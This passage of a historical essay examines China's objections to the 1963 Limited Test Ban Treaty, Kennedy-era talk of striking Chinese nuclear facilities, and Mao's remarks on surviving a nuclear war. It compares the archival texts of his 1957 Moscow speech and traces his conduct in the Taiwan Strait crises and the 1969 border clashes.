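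Beijing guessed much of this while the talks were still going on. On 22 July, according to the New Zealand Press Association's *China Claims Split Is Helping U.S*, the official Chinese news agency accused Washington of exploiting the Chinese-Soviet quarrel to win Soviet support for keeping China from becoming a nuclear power. That was a fair description of Harriman's mission, but Beijing wrongly assumed that the mission had succeeded.

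Harriman raised China with Gromyko again on 24 July, asking whether Moscow would encourage it to join. Gromyko said only that the broader the participation, the better. Two days later, after the treaty was initialled, Harriman finally had another long talk with Khrushchev, who said that he was "not concerned at all" about a Chinese bomb and expected China to become more restrained once it had one. Harriman suggested that Chinese weapons might one day be aimed at the Soviet Union, and Khrushchev retorted that they would advance the communist cause.

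Hughes reports that in private conversations that month, Khrushchev doubted that China would test within a year or two, and thought press reports that it would were "more invention than reflection of fact". China tested less than fifteen months later. Khrushchev also advised the Americans to leave Taiwan, recognise Beijing and admit it to the United Nations before it acquired nuclear weapons, which was the opposite of what Harriman had come to ask for.

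### What Moscow wanted

Khrushchev may have cared about the Chinese bomb even though he refused to discuss it. In a telegram of 18 July, quoted by the U.S. State Department, Harriman offered another explanation of why Khrushchev wanted a treaty. Harriman thought Khrushchev's first preoccupation was his fight with the Chinese for leadership of world communism. In his view, Khrushchev could not get China to sign, so he would gather as many other signatures as he could and leave China "isolated if possible as the only nation refusing to cooperate". Fallout was an emotional subject in poor countries, where the two communist powers competed for support.

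Harriman was guessing after three days of talks, and he called his idea a theory he was "beginning to piece together". Moscow's conduct after the signing fits the theory well, since Soviet propaganda contrasted the number of signatures with China's refusal to sign. But Khrushchev had other reasons to want a treaty. Harriman recorded in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16* that Khrushchev spoke at the start of the talks about the burden of military spending and about arms races that had ended in war throughout history.

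Hughes, head of the State Department's intelligence bureau, wrote his memorandum of 11 September after studying both the public quarrel and reports of these conversations. He did not believe Khrushchev was as calm as he appeared. Khrushchev had claimed that Chinese nuclear weapons would strengthen the communist bloc and so ease the Soviet Union's burden, but Hughes thought this was probably "mere bombast" for a Western audience. He suspected that the Soviets opposed a Chinese bomb and might even dread one.

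Hughes's best evidence predates the quarrel. The Chinese dated Moscow's promise of a sample atomic bomb and technical data for making one to 15 October 1957. Less than a month earlier, on 20 September, the Soviet Union had given the United Nations a disarmament memorandum that separated a test ban from the rest of disarmament and proposed that the nuclear powers should not place their weapons at the disposal of other states. Hughes found this hard to reconcile with a promise of nuclear aid to China. Perhaps Moscow hoped that an international agreement would release it from the promise. He thought it more likely that Moscow did not expect the aid to prevent an agreement and hoped that China would consent to one in return.

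The test ban was part of Soviet policy before Moscow used it against Mao, and that policy was hard to reconcile with a Chinese bomb. Hughes had no Soviet records, and he was explaining a rival's motives to an administration that already hoped Moscow feared China. His account is still careful. He points out where the Soviet statements contradict each other, and he expected Moscow to take a few limited steps to delay the Chinese bomb but thought drastic measures unlikely.

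### Plans to stop the programme by force

Washington also considered attacking China's nuclear plants. *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II* (Burr, 2014) describes a briefing book that American officials prepared for the Moscow talks in June 1963. One paper in it, "Aborting the ChiCom Nuclear Capability" ("ChiCom" was official slang for Chinese Communist), raised the possibility of joint action with the Soviet Union. On 21 June Kennedy asked a White House meeting how to handle China in Moscow. William Foster, who ran the government's arms control agency, replied that if the two powers could get together, they could deal with the Chinese "even if it required an accidental drop on their facilities", presumably meaning a bombing. Burr points out how hard it would have been to stage such an accident deep inside China.

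Khrushchev's answers put an end to any joint plan for the time being. The Americans went on looking for other ways to do it:

- In September 1963 they discussed options with Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of the Nationalist leader on Taiwan. The options ran from parachuting in sabotage teams to conventional and even nuclear attack.
- In November Taylor received a plan for air attacks on China and found it unsatisfactory.
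- In December William Bundy, an assistant secretary of defence, doubted that anything was "really feasible" and suggested passing the question to the committee that oversaw covert operations.

Robert Johnson, the State Department's expert on the subject, argued against a strike in April 1964. He thought American intelligence was too poor to locate every plant, so China might still build a bomb after a raid. An unprovoked attack would make the United States look like the main danger to peace in Asia. China could also portray it as a racist attempt to keep non-white countries "in a state of permanent military inferiority". Johnson did not think a Chinese bomb would matter enough to justify these risks. In September 1964, a month before the Chinese test, the American government decided against attacking on its own.

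Johnson had also concluded, in a longer study of October 1963, that even a regional nuclear force would have direct military value to China by deterring attacks on its territory. He thus accepted the main reason China gave for wanting the bomb, while colleagues were drawing up plans for such an attack. Another official, Helmut Sonnenfeldt, argued that month that a modest Chinese force able to threaten the Soviet Union but not the United States might even serve American interests.

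The planning proves that some of Kennedy's officials were serious about stopping China from getting the bomb. It also suggests that they did not expect the treaty alone to do this, because they would have had little need for a bombing plan if they had.

### Wedge, bomb or fallout

Historians disagree about how these motives fit together. Many see the treaty as part of a "wedge strategy" to drive China and the Soviet Union further apart. In Wang's survey of the literature, Gordon Chang dates this strategy from the start of Kennedy's presidency and treats the test ban as its high point. Lorenz Lüthi argues that Washington began to see the test-ban talks as a wedge only in late 1962. Noam Kochavi says a wedge policy won out in late 1962, and Shu Guang Zhang finds one in trade policy by mid-1962.

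Wang disagrees. He thinks the administration wanted to use the Sino-Soviet split to stifle the Chinese bomb and had no great wish to widen it, although it did try to prevent a reconciliation. His strongest argument is that Kennedy wanted Moscow to restrain Beijing, which required Moscow to keep some influence there. An earlier historian, Wan-chin Tai, interviewed former officials who remembered no intention of driving the two countries apart. Officials have an obvious reason to remember it that way, so Wang rightly relies more on the documents. He is less convincing when he says the plans to use force rule out an attempt to divide the two countries, because a government can pursue both.

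The documents from the Moscow talks support Wang's view. Harriman repeatedly asked the Soviets to do something about the Chinese bomb, and he would not have needed their answer if he had only wanted a quarrel between Moscow and Beijing. The difference hardly mattered to Beijing, since either policy required a Soviet-American agreement that China opposed.

Neither account explains why Kennedy signed after Khrushchev had refused to help. If China had been the "whole reason" for a ban, the refusal should have made the treaty nearly worthless to him. His other motives must have been strong enough for him to sign anyway. Burr and Montford stress public alarm over fallout, the desire for better relations after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, and pressure from allies. Kennedy himself worried about fallout. When his advisers discussed new atmospheric tests in April 1962, the note-taker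 recorded that "everyone but the President" seemed to think radiation in milk was no real problem. Britain, the third sponsor, paid little attention to China during the talks and regarded it as a problem for the Russians.

Another, less noble motive was public relations. In *Atmospheric Test Ban Treaty*, a memorandum to Kennedy written before the American atmospheric tests of 1962, Kaysen observed that if the Soviets rejected a ban, the United States would be in a better public position when its own tests began. He did not think this alone justified proposing one.

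### What a test teaches, and what a latecomer loses

China objected that the treaty, though it set the same rule for every state, restricted a state that had not yet tested more than one that had. Whether this was true depends on what weapon designers learn from a test.

China's first bomb was an implosion device, in which ordinary explosives squeeze a core of uranium-235 or plutonium until it is dense enough for a chain reaction, which a burst of neutrons then starts. Designers can rehearse the squeezing without a nuclear explosion by firing the explosives around a core of ordinary uranium and X-raying it as it collapses. They cannot rehearse the chain reaction this way. How much of the core fissions before the bomb blows itself apart depends on what happens in about a millionth of a second, under pressures and temperatures that no laboratory of the 1960s could reproduce. A full test reveals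 the yield, the total energy released, and other measurements help explain why it differed from what designers expected.

A state can build a crude bomb without testing it. The United States had never tested the design of the bomb it dropped on Hiroshima, a relatively simple type that fired one piece of uranium into another. Testing matters more for a warhead light enough for a missile, and most for a hydrogen bomb, in which a fission explosion must compress and ignite a second stage.

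All this is easiest to learn by testing in the open air. A crew needs only a tower or an aircraft to hold the bomb. Cameras film the fireball, and the speed of its growth gives the yield. Aircraft collect dust from the cloud, and chemists use it to work out how much of the core fissioned. The army can place vehicles and buildings at various distances to see what survives.

To test underground, a crew must first dig a shaft or tunnel deep enough to contain the explosion. Choosing the depth requires a good estimate of the highest possible yield, which a country new to testing is least able to make. If the estimate is too low, debris can escape across a border and put the country in breach of the treaty. Instruments have to send their readings up cables before the blast destroys them, and afterwards drillers bore into the radioactive rock for samples.

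A country that tests only underground cannot test a missile in flight with a live warhead or observe how blast and heat spread across open country. Very large explosions are also hard to contain underground. China's largest underground test, in 1992, had a yield of no more than about one megaton (the force of a million tons of TNT), while its largest atmospheric test, in 1976, reached four megatons.

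Signing in 1963 would have delayed China's bomb, made it more expensive and denied China some kinds of knowledge, but it would not have prevented the bomb. India, Pakistan and North Korea later carried out their first tests underground, and Kennedy's advisers already knew that a newcomer could do this. No one knows how long the delay would have been. China did not test underground until September 1969, but it was free to test in the open and had no need to hurry underground testing.

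The sponsors gave up much less, because they had already carried out many tests in the open air. The table below compares the five nuclear powers of the 1960s. The American and Soviet figures are rounded because published counts differ slightly, mainly over how to count simultaneous explosions.

| State | Joined the 1963 treaty | Tests to the end of 1963 | Tests after 1963 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | about 345 | about 685, all underground |
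| Soviet Union | Yes | about 220 | about 495, all underground |
| Britain | Yes | 23 | 22, all underground |
| France | No | 9 | about 200, in the atmosphere and underground |
| China | No | 0 | 45, of which 23 in the atmosphere and 22 underground |

The three sponsors carried out roughly twice as many tests after 1963 as before. In August 1963, before the Senate had voted on the treaty, the US Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission were already preparing a series of larger underground tests. Burr and Montford conclude that the treaty helped the superpowers develop their weapons by making underground testing routine. Britain, which had no large empty territory of its own, tested at the American site in Nevada, but China had no ally left that would have lent it a test site.

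### The Chinese programme after the treaty

China avoided these burdens by not signing. Hughes had expected this. He wrote that the treaty did not slow the development of Chinese nuclear weapons, but that it "casts some onus on Peiping for pursuing it" (Peiping was the Nationalist name for Beijing, which American officials still used). The treaty's ban on helping others to test did not hurt China either, because Soviet aid had already stopped. Hughes judged that Moscow had done almost everything it could, short of drastic measures, to slow China down, and that the departure of Soviet specialists in 1960 had done the most harm.

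China went from its first fission bomb to a full-scale hydrogen bomb in thirty-two months and six tests. It exploded the first bomb on a tower on 16 October 1964 and dropped another from an aircraft on 14 May 1965. On 27 October 1966 it fired a missile with a live nuclear warhead across its own territory to the test site. It tested the principle of a hydrogen bomb on 28 December 1966 and dropped a full-scale one, of about three megatons, on 17 June 1967. The United States had taken more than seven years to get from one to the other, though it had to discover that a hydrogen bomb was possible.

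The treaty barred its parties from conducting any of these six tests. If China had signed and complied, it could have tested the physics underground, but not the missile flight and probably not the three-megaton bomb. France's choices suggest that this restriction mattered. The French had tested underground in Algeria since 1961, but they returned to atmospheric testing when they moved to the Pacific in 1966, and exploded their first hydrogen bomb there in 1968.

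American forecasts provide no evidence of a delay after 1963. The State Department's *Communist China's Advanced Weapons Program* (1963), an intelligence estimate from the day before the treaty was initialled, concluded from new photographs that China had launched a more ambitious programme in the late 1950s than analysts had thought. According to Burr, the estimate allowed for a first test by early 1964, although most agencies privately expected it later. In August 1964 analysts still thought the test would probably come after the end of the year. China tested sooner than that, and used enriched uranium instead of the plutonium they had expected.

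China's test drew less condemnation than Washington had hoped. At a meeting two weeks afterward, Thompson reported that Rusk "was disappointed at the lack of opprobrium in world reactions". American officials saw no panic in East Asia except on Taiwan, where leaders called for an attack on the mainland. By then Rusk was looking to another agreement, a formal treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. In December 1963 he had told Canada's foreign minister that American interest in such a treaty was "95%" because of China.

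### How much of the charge holds

China was right that Washington wanted to hold it back. Kennedy said so repeatedly, his negotiator pursued this aim in Moscow, and his officials looked into bombing China's nuclear facilities. China's case against the Soviet Union is weaker. Like Washington, Moscow opposed a Chinese bomb, and it probably used the treaty to isolate Beijing, but it refused every American request for joint action against the Chinese programme.

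Calling the treaty a "fraud" is inaccurate, because its sponsors had motives unrelated to China and the end of their atmospheric tests benefited everyone, including the Chinese. "Monopoly" is more accurate, because the treaty let the states with the most test data keep gathering more and made a newcomer's early work slower and more expensive.

But this burden fell only on states that joined, so China escaped it by refusing. The test-ban talks may have harmed China more in 1959, when Moscow gave them as its reason for withholding the model bomb, than the treaty did in 1963.

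## Mao's remarks on nuclear war and the dispute over survival

The sponsors' largest claim was that a nuclear war would kill everyone, so everyone should help to prevent one. China's complaint about a nuclear monopoly did not address this claim, but Mao had disputed it for years. In November 1957 he told foreign communists in Moscow that half of mankind would survive such a war. The Soviet government used the remark in 1963 to argue that China's leaders did not care how many people died. Beijing published its own version of the passage on 1 September, and Moscow published a harsher one three weeks later.

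### The paper tiger and the talk with Nehru

Mao first called the atomic bomb a paper tiger in August 1946, in an interview with the American journalist Anna Louise Strong at Yan'an, his party's base in north-western China. The civil war had just resumed, and the United States, then the only country with the bomb, supported the Nationalists against him. Mao told Strong that American reactionaries used the bomb to scare people. He granted that it was a weapon of mass slaughter, but said that the people, not one or two new weapons, decide the outcome of a war.

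Mao discussed the interview again in a speech in Moscow eleven years later. In his own edited version, *Speech at a Meeting of the Representatives of Sixty-four Communist and Workers' Parties* (1957), he recalls that in 1946 he too had worried about losing. He had 900,000 guerrillas scattered among dozens of bases, against more than four million regular troops. He concluded from that war that one should despise the enemy as a whole but take him seriously in each battle. He compared this to a banquet, which a guest is sure of finishing but has to eat one mouthful at a time.

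A "paper tiger" is an enemy or weapon that looks terrifying and can kill, but cannot decide the outcome of a long struggle. In *Interview with Mao*, the American journalist Edgar Snow describes asking Mao in January 1965 whether he still believed the bomb was a paper tiger. Mao answered that this had been a figure of speech and that of course the bomb could kill people.

In October 1954 Mao argued about nuclear war with Nehru, who was visiting Beijing. The Chinese record of their talk on 23 October, the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Minutes of Chairman Mao Zedong's Second Meeting with Nehru* (1954), covers the likelihood of another world war at length. Mao later retold the argument at least three times, and his accounts differ:

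- In Moscow in 1957 he said he had told Nehru that if half of mankind died, the other half would remain.
- In Beijing in 1958 he said Nehru had feared that no government would be left to make peace, and that he had replied that the people would form a new one.
- To Snow in 1965 he repeated the exchange about governments, but said that nobody could know how many would die.

Mao's memory was unreliable on details. He told Snow that Nehru had been chairman of India's Atomic Energy Commission, a post held by the physicist Homi Bhabha. The figure of one half is part of the conversation with Nehru only in the Moscow account, and Mao may have added it for that audience.

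Mao spoke more wildly to the Finnish envoy, Carl-Johan Sundström, on 28 January 1955, during the First Taiwan Strait Crisis. *The Chinese People Cannot Be Cowed by the Atom Bomb* (1955) records him telling Sundström that the United States could not wipe out 600 million Chinese with its small stack of bombs. He said that even if the bombs blew a hole through the earth, it would hardly matter to the universe, though it might be a major event for the solar system.

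The most notorious version of Mao's remarks has the weakest source. UPI's *Mao's theory on atomic bomb* (1964) reports that Mao "is said to have told" a Yugoslav visitor in 1957 that China could lose 300 million people and still have many left. UPI added that he had never said this in public. When Snow asked about a similar story, Mao said he did not remember the remark but might have made it, and he did not want Snow to deny it for him.

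### Three texts of the Moscow speech

Mao addressed the Moscow meeting on 18 November 1957, weeks after the Soviet Union launched the first two satellites. An interpreter translated his unscripted speech into Russian, and the Soviet party's archive kept the Russian text. An English translation of that text, *Excerpt from the Unedited Translation of Mao Zedong's Speech at the Moscow Conference* (1957), gives the fullest context for his famous remarks on nuclear war.

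Most of what Mao said that day concerned steel and morale. He offered ten proofs that the socialist camp had overtaken the West. One was that Roosevelt and Churchill, with 70 million tons of steel, had still needed help against Hitler from Stalin, who had 9 million. Khrushchev had said that the Soviet Union would overtake America in fifteen years, and Mao thought that by then China might overtake Britain, raising its steel output from 5.2 million tons a year to about 40 million. He therefore wanted to use every means to secure fifteen years of peace, after which nobody would dare to fight the socialist camp.

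Mao then turned to what he called the worst case, in which the other side starts a nuclear war. He said that China's top leaders had discussed it several times, and that China had only grenades but its "elder brother", the Soviet Union, had the bomb. He guessed that the war might kill 900 million people, a third of the world's 2.7 billion, and thought this figure too low if atomic bombs really fell. Half would have been 1.35 billion. He said that imperialism would be gone, the whole world would be socialist, and the population would recover in fifty or a hundred years.

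The version Beijing published on 1 September 1963 closely matches the text Mao edited, which China later printed in his collected writings. The table shows the Chinese version beside the transcript and the passage Moscow quoted on 21 September.

| Point | Soviet archive transcript | Chinese version | Soviet quotation of 21 September 1963 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If half of mankind died | "it would not be that bad even if it were a half" | "if the worst came to the worst and half of mankind died" | "even half would not be so bad" |
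| Who starts the war | The imperialists | The imperialists | The imperialists |
| What China does | "First, let's try [our] forces", then goes back to construction | Wants peace, but if attacked fights first and builds afterwards | "let us first have a trial of strength", then goes back to construction |
| Whom Mao had argued with | Nehru | "a foreign statesman" | Nehru |
| Fifteen years of peace | Yes | Yes, in the text Mao edited | Left out |

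The transcript matches Moscow's wording almost line for line. It includes the remark that losing half would not be so bad and the phrase about trying forces, both of which are missing from Beijing's version. But the Soviet government took its quotation from the records of the meeting, and so probably from the same Russian text. The match therefore shows that Moscow copied its records faithfully, but it cannot confirm that the interpreter caught what Mao said in Chinese. No unedited Chinese recording has come to light.

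A speech Mao gave ten months later better supports the harsh wording. Speaking in Chinese to a Chinese audience, he said that even the death of half the people would be nothing to fear. A Chinese party publisher printed the speech in 1994. Mao clearly did talk this way, and the editing softened his words.

The Soviet Government put the most weight on the phrase "trial of strength", which it called an "orientation towards an armed conflict" and said could not be a slip of the tongue. But in Moscow's own quotation, the sentence begins with the condition that the imperialists impose a war on China, so Mao was describing what China would do after an attack. His words are bellicose, and he may have relished the prospect more than a responsible leader should, but they do not propose starting a war.

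The Soviet government also asked where and when China's leaders had ever said that socialism could defeat capitalism through peaceful competition. Mao had said so in the speech it was quoting, a few minutes before the passage on the dead. The two sides were to compete in steel during the fifteen years of peace, and he expected to win. Mao wanted peace out of self-interest, since China was weak and expected to become strong. This motive was more dependable than goodwill, because a war in 1957 would have deprived China of the growth it was counting on.

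Khrushchev had heard all this before from Mao himself. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Third Conversation of N.S. Khrushchev with Mao Zedong* (1958) records their meeting in Beijing on 2 August 1958. Mao said that war was terrible but that there was nothing to fear once someone unleashed it, and that China would rebuild afterwards "more calmly since there will be no capitalism". He added that China did not want war, and he thought peace was safe for another seven years, because twenty years had passed between the two world wars and only thirteen since the second. Khrushchev's only objection was that China should not alarm its enemies by seeming to prepare for war. He had just said himself that capitalism would perish in such a war, the last that capitalists would unleash.

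### Who fears whom more

Three weeks after that meeting China began shelling Jinmen, and on 5 September Mao explained himself to the Supreme State Council, a body of senior officials and public figures. In *Speech, Mao Zedong at the Fifteenth Meeting of the Supreme State Council* (1958), he offered eight opinions for his listeners to test over the next few years. He began by asking which side feared the other more. The Americans were afraid of fighting a war, he said, and "So are we." But the West was a little more afraid, because the East had more people on its side. Since both sides were afraid, he said, war would not break out.

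Mao's last point was that China should prepare for war anyway, as a safety factor. He said China opposed war because atomic and hydrogen bombs would kill many people, but the decision lay with the imperialists. He then said that the death of half the people would not be so terrifying, and at once called this "talk in extreme terms". The English translation has "half of our population", which sounds like an offer to sacrifice 300 million Chinese. In the Chinese text he speaks only of half the people. He was probably repeating what he had said in Moscow about mankind, since he went straight on to his argument with Nehru.

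Mao then argued that fear would protect nobody, because if the imperialists were determined to attack with atomic bombs, they would do so whether or not China was afraid. Fear would only discourage officials and the public. He said it was better for the Chinese to harden themselves, arm the militia with millions of rifles, fight if they had to and rebuild afterwards.

This argument holds only if nothing China does affects whether the enemy attacks. Fear may keep a government from provoking its enemy and so save lives. Mao's opening point also assumed that fear changes conduct, since he was counting on American fear to prevent a war. He could hold both views if he thought that the more frightened side gives way, and that China should therefore be less frightened than its enemy, or at least appear so.

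### Where Beijing broke the survival argument

Set out in full, the survival argument runs like this:

1. A nuclear war would destroy everyone, whatever their country or class.
2. Nothing that a state could gain or defend is worth this, so preventing such a war comes before all its other aims.
3. Restraints on nuclear weapons, such as a test ban, make the war less likely.
4. Every state should therefore accept them, whoever gains from them in other ways.

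When China argued against the 1963 treaty, it denied that this particular restraint made war less likely. In the dispute over Mao's words, it attacked the two earlier steps in the argument.

The Chinese government denied that a nuclear war would kill everyone. Its statement of 1 September 1963, as quoted in the Soviet reply, called that belief "pessimistic and full of despair" and said that such a war would kill at least half of the world's population. "Long Live Leninism!", an April 1960 article in the party magazine *Red Flag*, had said that if the imperialists forced such sacrifices on the world, the victorious peoples would soon build a far higher civilisation on the ruins of imperialism. The same passage opposed launching such a war because of the sacrifices it would impose on ordinary people, including Americans. According to Reuters' *Chou Says Most Want Revolution*, a press report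 of September 1963, Beijing defended the phrase about ruins and denied that it had ever advocated starting a nuclear war.

Mao's estimate that half of mankind might die was not especially optimistic. Daniel Ellsberg, who advised the Pentagon in 1961, later disclosed that the Joint Chiefs of Staff expected their war plan to kill about 600 million people, mostly in the Soviet Union, China and the countries around them. That was about a fifth of mankind, not counting deaths from any Soviet retaliation. Soviet scientists had warned their leaders in 1954 that nuclear arsenals might soon end all life. This was a stronger claim than Mao's, and nobody then had the evidence to prove it.

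The number of deaths matters less than Beijing supposed. A war that killed 1.35 billion people, half of humanity at the time, would give any sane government almost as strong a reason to prevent it as a war that killed everyone. The survival argument therefore still works, although it sounds weaker when only half would die.

China's other objection concerned the fear of nuclear war. In its statement of 1 September, China asked what policy to follow in the face of American nuclear threats: "to offer resistance or to surrender?" If a state places avoiding nuclear war above everything else and its rival knows this, the rival can demand an island, a military base or a signature on a treaty, and threaten war if refused. The frightened state has to give way every time, because no single demand is worth extinction. So the fear of extinction, which is supposed to protect everybody, helps whichever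 state is readier to make threats.

Beijing developed this argument in "Two Different Lines on the Question of War and Peace", a long article of 19 November 1963 by the editors of *People's Daily* and *Red Flag*. They charged that the Soviet leaders were using the horror of nuclear weapons to talk oppressed peoples out of revolution. They argued that imperialism was still the cause of war, even in the nuclear age, and that the way to prevent a world war was to stand up to the United States. They also wrote that a socialist country must never gamble with nuclear weapons or use them for blackmail. This was a criticism of Khrushchev, who had put missiles into Cuba in 1962 and then withdrawn them under American pressure.

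This is the better of the two objections. It does not depend on how many people would survive, and a state without the bomb had good reason to raise it after ten years of American threats. But the rival would also die, or at least suffer terribly, so it cannot get whatever it wants simply by making threats. Mao himself assumed this when he said that both sides were afraid. Resistance and surrender are also not the only choices, because an agreement can restrain the state that makes the threats as well. China could reasonably reply that the 1963 treaty did not do this, since it left the American arsenal in place, but that reply does not rule out a better treaty.

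### The Soviet answer and the small nations

China had spoken as if a nuclear war would destroy imperialism but the people would survive. Before the treaty, in an open letter of 14 July 1963, the Central Committee of the CPSU (1963), the leadership of the Soviet party, answered that the atomic bomb kills everyone within its range, regardless of class. In September the Soviet government returned to the point, saying that the imperialists would start the war but most of the dead would be workers and peasants.

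It also mocked the Chinese leaders for defending themselves by arguing over whether all of mankind would perish "or only half", and called any such forecast absurd. Once the bombs began to fall, it argued, governments and parties would no longer control how many people died, because that would depend on military technology and on how many countries the war drew in. It said the survivors could not quickly build a higher civilisation among radioactive ruins, since even countries that came through would be set back by decades and perhaps by centuries.

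The Soviet government said that no Soviet leader had ever considered surrender, and that an attack on the socialist camp would meet a crushing reply. In its view, the real choice was between working for peaceful coexistence and competing with the imperialists in raising tension. This was a fair correction of Beijing's false choice, but it was an easier position for a nuclear power to take. A government that could destroy its attacker could negotiate without looking weak. China had no nuclear weapons in 1963 and was losing confidence in its ally's.

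The Soviet government did not always argue honestly. It quoted a Chinese pamphlet on paper tigers to accuse Beijing of believing that the more people died, the better for the revolution. The passage is about reactionaries who create more revolutionaries by trying to crush revolutions with terror. It has nothing to do with nuclear war. Moscow also treated "Long Live Leninism!" as Mao's article, although *Red Flag* had published it in the name of its editors.

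The strongest Soviet argument concerned small countries, which a nuclear war might wipe out entirely. A Czechoslovak journalist told Tao Zhu, a member of the Chinese party's Central Committee, that a thermonuclear war might kill his entire nation of 13 million. By Moscow's account, Tao replied that in a war of annihilation the small socialist countries would have to "subordinate their interests to the common interests of the entire camp". Palmiro Togliatti, the leader of the Italian communists, worried that all of Italy would be destroyed. Another senior Chinese official told Soviet representatives that "other peoples would remain" and that Togliatti was wrong to make so much of the danger to Italy.

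The only source for both remarks is the Soviet government, which was collecting damaging quotations. They are still believable, because they follow from what Mao had said in public and others understood the speech the same way. Khrushchev recalled in his memoirs that the Czechoslovak leader, Antonín Novotný, was appalled by Mao's talk of losing 300 million Chinese and asked what would become of his own country's twelve million people.

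Nothing in Mao's reasoning adequately answers this. He counted mankind as a single total and asked whether enough would be left. But a nuclear war would probably kill nearly everyone in some countries, particularly the small, crowded ones in central Europe, and spare most people in others. Even if half of mankind did survive, that might be of no use to a Czech. China complained that two great powers had settled a matter of life and death in the 1963 treaty without asking other countries, but Tao Zhu was doing the same to Czechoslovakia.

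The Soviet policy did not give the small allies much more say. When Moscow promised in 1958 to answer a nuclear attack on China with its own nuclear weapons, it also put Prague at risk, though it did not tell the Czechoslovaks that their disappearance would be acceptable.

### Indifference, bluff or doctrine

The Soviet government wanted its readers to conclude that Mao was indifferent to mass death. The case for this is stronger than his defenders admit. He used the same figure for years, joked about the solar system, and declined to withdraw his remark about survivors when Snow gave him the chance. He was also slow to change course at home, where tens of millions of Chinese starved after the Great Leap Forward. But his critics usually leave out remarks that point the other way. In Moscow he called the deaths "very scary", and in September 1958 he gave them as his reason for opposing war.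 He told Snow that nuclear war would certainly not be a good thing, and that anyone who had to fight should use only conventional weapons.

Many Western observers thought Mao was bluffing. A country without the bomb cannot retaliate with one, but it can make nuclear threats against it useless by appearing not to care. The timing of events in 1955 fits this reading well, since Mao would hardly have started a weapons programme if he believed the bomb did not matter. He approved the programme on 15 January and told the Finnish envoy on 28 January that the bomb could not intimidate China. Three days later, in *Address by Zhou Enlai at the Plenary Session of the Fourth Meeting* (1955), Zhou told the government that China was far behind and needed to "master atomic energy".

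The columnist Joseph Alsop reported the boast from Taipei in February 1955, and the CIA's *Alsop Report of Mao Tse-tung's Conversation with Finnish Ambassador* (1955) shows that it became the subject of a briefing for the National Security Council in Washington. Mao kept up the tone for years. Arms Control Wonk (2014), a blog on nuclear policy, recounts that in 1959 he congratulated a Chinese world champion by calling ping-pong the country's "spiritual nuclear weapon". Chinese physicists were already working on actual nuclear weapons by then.

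Mao said the same things to his allies, which bluffing does not explain. He had little reason to bluff Khrushchev in August 1958, when he still counted on Soviet bombs. His remarks at the Moscow meeting are easier to understand as an attempt to give communists confidence. Western parties had lost members after Soviet troops crushed the Hungarian uprising of 1956, and Mao complained that people in the socialist countries, and even in the communist parties, still believed in American strength. He used all ten of his proofs to argue that people matter more than steel, and making an exception for the bomb would have undermined that argument. By 1960 China was competing with Moscow for the same audience, which gave it another reason to keep saying that revolutionaries need not be afraid.

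The explanations overlap. A doctrine that forbids fear is useful to a government that must not show any, and Mao may have persuaded himself of much of it. Three crises in which nuclear war was a real possibility are better evidence than his remarks of what he was prepared to risk.

### Conduct in three crises

China's restraint in the crisis of 1954–55 suggests that Mao was not indifferent to the risk of nuclear war. Its forces shelled Jinmen, and on 18 January 1955 they captured Yijiangshan, a small island further north where the Nationalists had troops but the Americans did not. When the American navy helped the Nationalists leave the neighbouring Dachen islands in February, Chinese forces let them go. In March President Eisenhower said publicly that he saw no reason why the United States should not use nuclear weapons against military targets in a war. On 23 April, at the Asian-African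 conference in Bandung, Zhou said that China did not want war with the United States and offered to negotiate. The shelling died down, and the two countries' ambassadors began talks in Geneva on 1 August.

Historians disagree about whether the American threats made China back down. Mao probably had no plan to take Jinmen that year, in which case he gave up little by stopping. But his premier was asking for talks twelve weeks after Mao had joked about a hole through the earth, which suggests that Mao was not indifferent to the threats.

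Mao took a greater risk in 1958. Before he ordered the bombardment of Jinmen on 23 August, he asked Ye Fei, the general in charge, whether his guns could avoid hitting the American advisers on the island. Ye said they could not, according to his memoirs, and Mao went ahead. He admitted to the Supreme State Council that he had not expected a few shells to throw the whole world into such an uproar. But on 6 September Zhou offered to reopen the ambassadors' talks, and when American warships began escorting Nationalist supply convoys the next day, Mao ordered the batteries to fire only on the Nationalist ships and not to shoot back if the Americans opened fire. In October China announced a ceasefire and then began shelling the island on alternate days, which continued the dispute without threatening to capture the island.

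In 1963 the Chinese and Soviet governments disagreed about who had kept China safe five years earlier. In its statement of 1 September, Beijing maintained that there had been no possibility of nuclear war in 1958, and that the Soviet leaders had spoken up only once they were sure of it. Moscow produced a letter of 15 October 1958 in which Mao thanked the Soviet party and wrote that China had "already now received powerful support". The dates of the Soviet warnings partly support Beijing's account. Khrushchev first warned Eisenhower a day after Zhou offered talks, and he explicitly threatened to answer atomic weapons with atomic weapons only on 19 September, after the talks had begun in Warsaw. But Beijing was wrong to say that nuclear war had been impossible. American commanders had plans to strike Chinese airfields with nuclear weapons if China tried to take the islands, although Eisenhower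 reserved the decision for himself.

The most damaging evidence against Mao from this crisis comes from Gromyko, who visited Beijing secretly in September 1958. In his memoirs, published thirty years later, Gromyko claimed that Mao had proposed luring American troops deep into China so that the Soviet Union could destroy them there with nuclear weapons. Chinese officials denied that Mao had said this. If Gromyko remembered correctly, Mao was willing to see nuclear explosions on Chinese soil, but only after an invasion. The proposal does not match the orders Mao gave his gunners that week.

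By 1969 China had its own bomb, and its nuclear-armed opponent was the Soviet Union. On 2 March Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet border patrol on Zhenbao, a disputed island in the Ussuri river, and killed about thirty men. Beijing blamed the Soviet side, but most historians now think that China planned the attack as a warning. The attack was reckless, because the Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear weapons and China had no missile that could reach Moscow. It fits Mao's belief that showing no fear deters an enemy.

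The Soviet Union struck back on the island on 15 March and destroyed a Chinese patrol in Xinjiang in August. That month a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react if Moscow attacked China's nuclear plants. Six years earlier Kennedy had wanted to put much the same question to Khrushchev. Hints of a strike appeared in the press, and the Chinese leaders took them seriously. On 11 September Zhou met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at Beijing airport, and they agreed that both sides should avoid further clashes. In the days before border negotiations opened on 20 October, Mao and most of the leadership left the capital in case the aircraft bringing the Soviet delegation was cover for an attack, and the army went on alert and dispersed. City residents were soon digging shelters.

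Beijing had been right in 1963 that a nuclear threat can move a frightened government, and in 1969 such a threat moved China's own government to talk. But China did not surrender. It kept its claim to Zhenbao and continued testing nuclear weapons during the talks. The Soviet government had told it in 1963 that a threatened state could do roughly this.

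## The no-first-use pledge of 1964 and what became of it

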